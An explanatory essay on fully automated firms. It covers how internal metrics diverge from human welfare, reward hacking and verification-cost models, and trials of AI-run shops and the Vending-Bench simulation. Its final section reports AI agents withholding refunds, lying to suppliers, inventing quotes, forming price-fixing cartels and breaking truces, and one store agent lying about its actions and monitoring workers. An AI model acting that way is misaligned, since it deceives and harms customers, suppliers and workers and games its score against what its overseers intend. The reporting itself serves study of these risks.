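# Fully automated firms, the metrics they optimise, and human welfare

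## What is a fully automated firm, and how can its goals part from human welfare?

A fully automated firm is a company in which software, with robots for physical work, makes and carries out nearly all decisions about management, production and trade. So far developers have put AI agents in charge of small shops, mostly as experiments. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers are asking what would happen if large companies were automated too. A recurring worry is that a firm can do well on every metric it tracks while the people it exists to serve become worse off.

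A firm's goals can diverge from human welfare without malice or faulty machinery. This already happens in firms that people run, which is one reason consumer and environmental laws exist. The open questions are whether automation widens the gap, by how much, and whether the gap could spread from single firms to a whole economy.

### Who decides in a firm

A firm buys labour, materials and equipment, turns them into goods or services under one management, and sells the result. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could hire one another task by task on the open market. He answered that firms avoid the cost of arranging each transaction separately. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) retells Coase's argument, saying that nobody wants to recruit staff and lease premises afresh each day.

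A firm's owners fund it and take the profit. Its customers have no role in running it and can only buy from it or go elsewhere. In a large company, the owners are shareholders, often thousands of them with a small stake each, who leave managers to run the business. Scattered shareholders cannot watch managers closely, so managers may serve their own interests at the shareholders' expense. Lawyers and economists call this the agency problem, and Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, explain much of company law as a response to it.

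Automation enters such an organisation by degrees. Armour and Eidenmüller separate AI that assists a human decision, AI that augments it and AI that decides autonomously. A taxi company, which is one of their own examples, allows a slightly finer scale:

| Degree of automation | What the software does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Forecasts demand in each district | Where to send the cars, and everything else |
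| Automated tasks | Dispatches cars and bills passengers | Fares, hiring, purchases, strategy |
| Automated management | Also sets fares, buys cars and schedules staff | Broad aims, at a few board meetings a year |
| No human decision-maker | Also drives, borrows and plans expansion | Nothing in the ordinary run of business |

The last row describes a fully automated firm, and a firm still counts as one if its board merely approves whatever the software proposes. Firms can automate management before physical work. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional retrospective, they do so, and many keep human workers for physical jobs until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. Armour and Eidenmüller expect the earliest real cases to be narrow, such as a subsidiary that owns a single self-driving taxi, takes its orders and sends its bills. A business that small does not need an AI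 with the full range of human abilities.

Legislators have started to write rules for fully automated firms, though the drafts still require some people. In May 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill for a new class of AI-operated business (PYMNTS, 2026, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*). The bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, is considering a law that would let AI agents manage a company (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Such a company would need one person, according to Cawley (2026, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*). On 26 October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, James Comer, wrote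 to the state's governor to ask for documents (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*).

A firm can be fully automated in every way that matters to its customers even if a person signs the papers, as long as that person never overrules the software. A firm can also seem more automated than it is. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board, but Armour and Eidenmüller note that Vital was legally only an observer.

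### Metrics, proxies and externalities

An internal metric is the quantity that a firm's systems work to raise, such as weekly profit per store for a supermarket chain. Human directors can follow a much vaguer goal. German law requires the management board of a stock corporation to act in the company's best interests, and Armour and Eidenmüller observe that this phrase leaves the board considerable discretion. Software that optimises needs an exact objective, including how much the share price counts, over how many years, which other goals matter, and what happens when they conflict. Somebody has to write that down, or the system has to learn it from examples. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) imagine firms whose software learned its objective by copying human business leaders. Nobody ever wrote down that objective, which is a blend of profitability,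 size, market share and social status.

Much of what matters to people is hard to measure, so firms use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A hotel cannot observe whether its guests slept well, so it watches its review score instead. In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) treats maximising a single measurable objective as basic to AI systems. Anything unmeasured therefore enters the calculation through a proxy or is left out. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes engagement and revenue as proxies that are too narrow, and shareholder value, productivity and gross domestic product as incomplete measures of welfare.

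A proxy is most reliable when nobody is under pressure to raise it. Suppose a call centre counts how many calls each employee finishes in an hour. While the count is only a statistic, it gives some indication of who is good at the job. Once the manager bases pay on it, staff learn to cut off callers with difficult problems. A measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed it in British monetary policy in the 1970s. It happens because people can raise the number either by doing more of what it stands for or by weakening the link between the two, and they put their effort into whichever is easier. If the link weakens far enough, the result is decoupling, in which the metric keeps rising but the welfare it used to track does not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the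 same problem in AI agents whose output satisfies measurable proxies but violates what people intended.

Externalities are a different problem, because a metric can be perfectly accurate and still leave out the harm. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. For example, when a courier's vans idle outside a school, the price of a parcel includes the cost of the diesel but not the cost of the children's asthma.

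*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a less obvious externality. In its illustrative example, a job pays 100 and software can do it for 30, so a firm saves 70 by automating it. The dismissed worker makes up 30 of the lost wage elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automated the job bears 3.5 of that loss and its nine rivals bear the other 31.5. If s is the saving, ℓ the lost sales and N the number of firms, each firm weighs s against ℓ/N, but maximising their combined profit requires weighing s against ℓ. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them jointly. The excess is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate, provided that neither the firm's choice nor the joint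 optimum hits a limit. On these figures, firms in a market with very many competitors automate at twice the rate that would maximise their combined profit.

The model is simple, with fixed wages and owners who spend nothing in the industry, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the excess persists when they relax both assumptions. It is useful here because each firm measures its own profit correctly and acts on it, yet both workers and owners end up worse off.

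Replacing managers with software changes where a firm's aims go wrong. Armour and Eidenmüller expect the problem of choosing and specifying the goal to replace the agency problem, since an algorithm has no interests of its own and simply optimises the goal it has. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), a Columbia Law School site, argues that this matters for the law because fiduciary duties, bonuses and penalties all presume an agent with motives that the law can influence. Patel is more optimistic about the inside of the firm, where every employee would work only for the bottom line. But he expects a worse agency problem between AI managers, who would know everything about the business, and shareholders, who would know roughly nothing. He is 25% confident in the whole picture.

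### What "human welfare" can mean

Whether a firm serves people well depends on how welfare is measured. Economists mostly measure it by satisfied preferences, so that a person is better off with whatever they would choose. They express this in money by finding the sum that the person would value equally. Someone who is indifferent between three euros and two apples values the apples at three euros. Kasy also describes measures based on what people have and can do. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a list of basic goods that includes health, rights and income, and the economist Amartya Sen proposed the range of lives effectively open to a person. Such measures capture health and security better than a record of choices does. Long-run survival is a separate issue because it concerns people who do not yet exist, and Kasy asks whether to count future generations at all.

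A firm can meet one standard and fail another. A lender whose customers repeatedly take out expensive short-term loans satisfies a preference with each loan, but may be ruining their financial security.

Somebody also has to add people up. In Kasy's notation a policy changes social welfare by

dF = Σ ωᵢ dVᵢ

where dVᵢ is the change in person i's welfare and ωᵢ is the weight that person gets. If the dVᵢ are in euros and all the weights are equal, one more euro for a billionaire counts for as much as one more euro for somebody who is starving.

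McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, studies an economy with no human involvement in production or management, and takes its purpose to be maximising what consumers get, weighted by market price. On this view, purchases are votes on what to make. McAllester grants that the rich have more votes than the poor, whose needs are more pressing, that the sick need different things from the healthy, and that people differ in their basic values. He thinks prices would reflect human value better if every consumer had the same basic income, and then sets the fairness questions aside to do the mathematics.

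Some people have no influence on a firm's sales. A patient who cannot afford a medicine does not add to demand for it, however much she needs it. A family living downwind of a factory may never buy its product, and people born in 2100 buy nothing now. Sales are evidence about welfare, but they are best for measuring what customers with money want and almost worthless for judging whether people will survive.

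### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on this subject often run together a claim about a firm, a claim about an economy and a claim about survival.

The easiest claim to support is that one firm's metric can diverge from human welfare. Accident records, complaints and pollution data can show this for existing companies, and trials in which AI agents run a business can test it for automated ones. But showing it for one firm does not settle much about the wider economy, because customers can leave a bad firm, rivals can undercut it and courts can fine it.

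The claim about a whole economy is that most firms drift from what people need and that the corrections for this drift fail together, so evidence for it has to concern those corrections. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point to two ways the American economy depends on its people: consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product, and pay for labour is about 60%. They argue that if AI takes over the labour, income stops going mainly to workers, households can spend less, and the economy can do well by its usual measures while serving people less and less. How far that goes depends on who owns the machines and what governments redistribute.

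Automation that no longer depends on workers does not necessarily harm them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models the point at which automation can fund its own expansion without workers' savings. In the model, adding AI labour always increases the saving that finances this expansion, but it lowers human wages if AI substitutes closely for people and raises them if it does not.

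To show that automated firms threaten human survival, one would also need evidence that they could take the land, water or energy that people live on, and that people could no longer stop them. Kulveit and colleagues separate this claim from the rest of their argument, so a reader can accept the rest and still doubt it. In what they call relative disempowerment, people lose their say over the economy but may live no worse than they do now. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, requires something more, such as AI systems outbidding them for scarce resources.

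### Where the worry comes from

The AI researcher Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell trace the fear of machines with the wrong goal to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 about the difficulty of getting the right purpose into a machine. Critics of the corporation had a similar complaint that did not involve computers. One version, from an essay in the British Academy Review (2018), is that business should profit from solving people's problems, not from causing them. In 2016 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander combined the two concerns in the "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans. Pueyo (2019), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, added a mechanism by which firms with no effective owners might outgrow firms that pay their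 profits to households. Critch gave the idea its best-known form, the production web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), and retold it with Russell in 2023. These were all arguments or stories, but in 2026 economists began to supply more of the theory. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI developed inside an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to take on that goal, while Catalini and colleagues model a "Hollow Economy" of high nominal output and collapsing usefulness. The models by Edhan and Hellman and by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are narrower and easier to check. They are relevant to the claim about an economy, but only through what people earn, save and spend.

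## Why would automation widen the gap between a firm's metric and what people need?

Employees do a lot of work that nobody measures or pays for. For example, a nurse notices that a patient has stopped eating, or a plumber warns a customer that the cheap boiler will not last. Firms get this work partly because employees care about more than their pay and partly because most employers do not tie pay closely to a metric, and automation could remove both conditions.

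### Strong rewards and unmeasured work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer has a good measure of output. Most jobs involve several tasks, and rewarding one draws workers' attention from the others. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill whatever was on the test.

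In the simplest version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into measured work and t₂ into unmeasured work. The employer gains B(t₁, t₂), the worker bears a cost C(t₁, t₂), and the wage is a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured output. If the measure is exact, the best reward is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more of each kind of work, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The right bonus is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of what the worker stops doing. It can be zero or even negative.

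Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose care and advice cannot. They assume that a job done with no care is worth nothing, and that the builder can shift attention freely between keeping to the schedule and taking care. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder then puts all their attention into the schedule. Under a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and will divide their attention as the homeowner asks.

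Firms do seem to hold back incentives in this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to McDonald's and Burger King, which at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason not to ruin it to increase this month's takings. The pattern fits the theory but does not rule out other explanations.

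Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage assumes that workers enjoy their work up to some limit and will do that much without extra reward. A system that acts only to raise its metric does no unrewarded work, so an employer cannot improve its behaviour by weakening the reward.

Suppose a worker has ten units of effort to divide between measured work m and unmeasured work u, and the value of the result is √(m × u). The best split is 5 and 5, which gives a value of 5. A worker who cares about both the metric and the job might choose 7 and 3, for a metric of 7 and a value of about 4.6. A worker who cares only about the metric chooses 10 and 0, for a metric of 10 and a value of 0.

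Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents and supply a way to describe the cases in between. They write λ for the degree to which the score, as opposed to the aim behind it, drives an agent's behaviour. A task that deserves weight w gets only (1 − λ)w if nobody measures it. If the score includes it with weight r, it gets (1 − λ)w + λr. Setting w to ½ for both tasks and r to 1, and letting the logarithm of effort stand for quality, gives these splits:

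| λ | Measured work (the metric) | Unmeasured work | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.98 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the value is lost late. Going from 5 to 7 raises the metric by 40% and removes 8% of the value, while going from 9 to 10 raises the metric by 11% and removes all the value that is left. A firm that automated gradually and watched only the metric could see steady improvement throughout.

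Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured work gets too little effort whenever the evaluation is incomplete and λ is above zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) shows a worse outcome for a system that optimises only a proxy. If the proxy omits some of the things that matter, and the optimisation runs until it settles at a final state, everything omitted ends at its minimum. This generalises the 10-and-0 case.

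A proxy can fail even if it includes the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that gives a large reward M for reaching the goal and a small one for reaching a stepping stone on the way. In its main example, an agent that stays at the stepping stone earns M/20 on average. An agent that goes on to the goal collects M once but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average is lower. The agent therefore maximises the proxy by never leaving the stepping stone. Profit, like the stepping stone, is a means to other things. If a drug company's software gave even slight weight to cash in hand alongside cures, and cures were rare and slow, it might maximise its objective by simply accumulating cash.

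Wang and Huang also expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools needs one check, ten tools need 55 checks and a hundred need 5,050. A firm that runs five checks per tool would then complete 91% of the checks it needs with ten tools, but only 10% with a hundred. An automated firm that sets prices, buys stock, schedules deliveries and answers complaints has many interactions to check. For example, a price cut may bring in more orders than its vans can carry. This count gives every pair equal weight, though, and in practice many hardly matter.

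Wang and Huang also accept that measured work can improve unmeasured quality, as when a bakery cleans its kitchen to reduce waste and also reduces food poisoning. They accept that their result fails where evaluation covers everything, which formal verification can sometimes achieve. But their claim to cover every kind of evaluation goes too far, since a single score that moved exactly with true value would distort nothing. Profit is not such a score, because it leaves out externalities.

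### The battery company

In a firm run by people, λ is well below 1, often for reasons nobody planned. Scott Alexander's account of the ascended economy gives the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology improves human life, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a very large yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars and drives her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but almost everyone involved has some other purpose.

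Alexander then replaces these people one by one. An algorithm designs the batteries, so no one is left in the laboratory to be ashamed of a dangerous one. Robots run the factory, so no worker breathes the fumes or has a child at the school next door. Software replaces the chief executive, whom a court could have sent to prison. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and eventually the company sells its batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other firms. Each replacement can make commercial sense without anyone deciding that the company should stop serving people.

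Some people in this story restrain the company more than others. A yacht doesn't benefit the public, and a retired shareholder with a small stake has almost no influence on battery design. Replacing such shareholders changes who receives the profit more than it changes how the factory runs. Losing the inventor, the workers and the managers matters more, because they can see what the company is doing and can refuse to take part.

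Human workers fill in what their instructions leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and that law and culture supply the missing terms. A builder who promises to finish by Friday knows without asking that he may not block the neighbour's drive all week to do it. An AI system's reward function is also incomplete, but the system does not automatically have this legal and cultural background. They treat this as a research problem and propose building AI that can fill gaps as people do. Modern language models have at least some of the background because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing. Experiments are needed to find out how reliably they act on it when they run a business.

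*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable or when the agent should ask permission. An employer who gave a person that task would rely on incentives, supervision and the threat of punishment to cover what the instruction left out. Kolt doubts that these would work as well on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at a speed and scale no supervisor can match.

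One objection is that people bring fraud, laziness and cruelty to work as well as conscience. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils test answers to improve her own performance rating. Software has no use for personal luxuries, and it need not bully junior staff or neglect its work. If managers' private aims do more harm than good in a particular firm, replacing the managers with software could bring the firm closer to what people need.

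This reply is right about many firms, but removing a vice doesn't always help people. Removing theft or cruelty is clearly good. Removing laziness is less clearly good, since a landlord who never gets round to raising the rent leaves money with the tenants. Human faults also vary, so a dishonest manager may have an honest deputy who reports him, whereas copies of one program are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Whether automation helps or harms on balance depends on how the software behaves and how well people check it.

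### When checking costs more than doing

Checking has a price, and the model by Catalini and colleagues turns on how that price compares with the price of automation. For each task the cost to automate is

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

where H is a measure of the task's complexity, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is private knowledge such as a firm's own records. The cost to verify is

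c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

where w is an expert's wage, t_fb is the time before the result shows whether the work was good, and S_nm is the expert's experience. Firms automate a task when c_A is lower than the wage. They can afford to verify it when c_H is lower than B, the most that they are willing to spend on checking.

When a food company's software changes a recipe, sales show within a week whether customers like the taste. Any effect on their hearts may take twenty years to appear, which by the formula makes it about a thousand times as expensive to verify. The company also has little reason to set a high B, since it may never pay for the heart disease. It therefore checks what sells but not the slow effects on health.

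Catalini and colleagues write m_A for the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and m_H for the share that people can afford to verify. They call the difference, Δm = m_A − m_H, the measurability gap. More computing power raises m_A towards 1, but m_H depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly.

Experience may even shrink if software takes the junior jobs. In the reduced version of the model, experience settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d, where T_m is time spent on ordinary measurable work, T_sim is time spent on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which skill fades. Losing junior jobs lowers T_m, so fewer people become experienced enough to check the software. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That supports the claim that software takes junior jobs,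 but it does not yet show a shortage of experts. Experts who correct the software add to the problem, because their corrections become data for automating more of their own work.

Unchecked work is harmful in the model only to the extent that it departs from what people intended. Alignment, written τ, runs from 0 to 1 and changes according to

dτ/dt = (1 − τ) × T_nm − τ × η × Δm

where T_nm is human time spent on steering and verification, and η is how fast behaviour drifts when nobody can check it. A negative gap counts as zero. The resulting waste is

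X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

where L_a is the amount of agent labour in use and s_v is the share of it that people can verify. Catalini and colleagues call this waste "counterfeit utility". One of their examples is a tutoring program that scores well on pupil satisfaction because it hands out the answers. Another is a fund that earns steady returns while building up a risk of ruin.

Suppose agents can do every task, people can verify 60% of them, and η is 1, so the gap is 0.4. If T_nm is 0.1, alignment settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and 32% of agent labour is wasted. Raising T_nm to 0.5 lifts alignment to 0.56 and cuts the waste to about 18%. These figures are only illustrative because nobody has measured η or τ for a real economy.

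Several of the main results follow almost directly from the assumptions. In the formula, computing power lowers the cost of automation without limit, but no equivalent term lowers the cost of human verification. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. They assume that automation reduces human practice and that drift is proportional to the gap. They also assume that unverified agent labour adds nothing to output, although plenty of unchecked work is good.

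The most disputable assumption concerns AI that checks other AI, which could make verification about as cheap as execution and close the gap. Catalini and colleagues argue that a checker built like the agent will share its blind spots, and they represent this by multiplying the drift by a large number. The concern is reasonable, but the size of the number should depend on the task. A program that checks a formal mathematical proof shares few blind spots with the system that wrote it, while a language model judging whether another treated a customer fairly may share many.

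The gap between the share of tasks agents can do and the share people can verify, Δm, can mislead, as Catalini and colleagues partly acknowledge. Suppose agents can do half of all tasks and people can verify only the other half. Then Δm is zero and the model shows no drift, yet nobody can check anything the agents do. A better measure of danger is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

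These equations alone do not produce the Hollow Economy, in which measured output is high but of little real use. They subtract waste, X_A, from the resources available for investment, which slows the growth of capital. But agent labour in the model is proportional to capital, so with τ and s_v fixed, waste acts like faster depreciation of capital. If people also consume a fixed share of output, the economy settles at a lower level of capital rather than collapsing. The equations also do not produce the boom in measured output, because they exclude unverified work from output. The boom requires the further assumption that firms book sales of defective work at full price and buyers discover the defects much later.

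That step is plausible, and it has happened on a small scale. Catalini and colleagues cite Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued houses. Zillow relied on the model and bore the losses itself, so it had a strong reason to stop. The danger is greater when someone else bears the losses, which is why Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms willing to pay for more checking.

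### A hundred layers of firms

A single firm's errors may be small enough to ignore, but Alexander worried that they could compound when many firms stand between a raw material and a human customer, each with an aim slightly different from that of the firm it supplies. If each firm keeps 99% of the aim passed to it, a chain of a hundred firms keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per firm, the chain would keep about 90%, and at 95%, less than 1%.

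The calculation assumes that the losses compound and that no customer corrects them. How the losses compound depends on the direction of the errors. A ship that steers 8 degrees off course still makes 99% of the intended progress, so each firm's error is like a turn of about 8 degrees from the previous firm's course. If the turns go left or right at random, the average progress after a hundred firms is the same 37%. If they all go the same way, which is more likely when every firm runs similar software, the eleventh firm is heading almost at right angles to the original aim. If each firm reverses the previous firm's turn, the errors cancel.

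Correction changes the result even more. Suppose the buyer at every layer has the supplier correct a tenth of the accumulated error. The chain then settles at about 92% of the original aim, however long it grows. If buyers have only a hundredth corrected, it settles near 50%. Modest checking at every step therefore helps more than a small improvement in each firm's accuracy, and automation is most dangerous to a long chain if it makes that checking too expensive.

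Buyers can correct only the faults they can find in what they buy. A carmaker will send back steel that cracks, but it cannot detect the steelworks' dust pollution by inspecting the steel. Harm of that kind accumulates along the supply chain even when every firm supplies exactly what the next one ordered.

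## What do AI agents do when they are put in charge of a business?

Since 2025, developers have put AI agents in charge of vending machines, a shop, a café and many simulated businesses. In these trials, an agent tries to increase profit or a bank balance, and observers can see whether it also does things these figures don't measure, such as refunding a customer whose drink was faulty.

### Real shops and freelance projects

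Most of the trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Language models chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people restocked the machines for a fee when an agent asked.

The AI developer Anthropic ran a similar shop in its lunchroom with Andon Labs' help. The shopkeeper, a version of the Claude model called Claudius, lost money, and its customers benefited. Anthropic says that employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that for a time it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

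In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. The owners gave an AI agent, Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, says the shop has no human decision-makers. Its management is almost fully automated, but the shop still depends on people for physical work, legal obligations and starting money.

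The first weeks went badly. A reporter found two boxes of a knock-off Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, many candles and no price tags (The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026)). KTVU reported muddled staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. The shop had taken in only $2,000 by then, according to the Retail Owners Institute. It quotes Petersson's co-founder as saying that Luna can do each task separately but may lack some strategic ability. *On Running a Real Business*, a web page written in Luna's voice 13 days after the opening, is more positive, reporting rising revenue, deals with local artists and a book club. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

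Some of the errors affected people. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that Luna lied about what it had done in the store, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which gives little detail, so it is weak evidence of how serious these incidents were.

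Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Other agents under Mona handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, puts the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor (roughly $5,000) and says Mona lost money on one event it held for exposure.

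Another company, Skyfall, plans to buy a business for an AI to run. An established business could be more informative than a new shop because it already has accounts, customers and staff, so observers could compare it before and after the AI takes over.

A fully automated firm also needs software that can do the work it sells. The Remote Labor Index measures this by counting how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best agent still fails on more than half of the projects, but the top score has risen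 more than sixteenfold in 13 months. In each project, though, a client has already decided what needs doing, and in a firm that decision is much of the manager's job.

### Vending-Bench and its Arena

Andon Labs can repeat a simulated year of business as often as it likes, which it can't do with a real shop. In its main simulation, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. According to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the results, the second version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, according to the Japanese technology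 site TechFeed.

The agent's instruction is to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" after one year, and that balance is its only score. A refund lowers the score unless it brings in later sales, and a lie that gets a discount raises it. In Wang and Huang's notation, λ is the degree to which the score drives behaviour, so following the instruction fully would mean a λ of 1. Whether the agent does so depends on what it learned in training.

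In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option. The instruction used for one Anthropic model included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents; *Andon Labs*, a guide to the company's role in Anthropic's safety testing, quotes part of it. Agents can report one another to the management. In the July 2026 tests, every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody acted on any of them.

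Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in the solo test, far more than any model in the table below made.

| Model | Money made | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 alone | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | More than Opus 4.7 in the Arena | Paid refunds, quoted real prices, joined some cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less than earlier Opus models alone | Fixed prices, though less often |
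| Claude Fable 5 | Last of three in the Arena | Lied to a supplier, started every cartel in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 alone, about $7,000 in the Arena | Ignored refunds, invented quotes, broke 11 truces |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 in the Arena | Paid refunds, broke two truces |

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Opus 4.6 ended its year with 46% more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which made $5,478. Inc. reports that it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then, after further reasoning, kept the money. According to Claude World, its review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and put the saving at hundreds of dollars. It also told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, though it was buying from competitors too, and got a 40% price cut. Claude World adds that in the Arena the model recruited all three of its rivals into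 a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, denied it months later, and sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to competitors who had run short.

Its successor, Opus 4.7, also invented supplier quotes, and it paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received similar requests and paid them all. It quoted real prices to suppliers and still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Its only questionable conduct was joining price cartels, and in five later Arena runs it turned down every invitation to join one.

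Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports some price-fixing but no deception of the kind the company had found in the previous models. After one price-fixing agreement, the model raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and threatened other sellers with a price war if they broke the agreement.

Most of Opus 4.8's losses had little to do with good behaviour. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document around a hundred times per run. When Andon Labs had the model reason less, its score improved, possibly because it filled its working memory less often and so forgot less. Its weaker bargaining may be connected to honesty, though. Opus 4.7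 invented rival quotes to talk suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

Fable 5 returned to some of the older tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes its plan to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then dictate its prices. In five Arena runs against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel. In a separate set of simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails involved collusion too.

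The written reasoning is more revealing than the counts, because it shows that a model can state a rule and still act against it. In one run, Fable 5 rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later proposed it to a rival on the grounds that it could pass as "market stabilization".

In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. In the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

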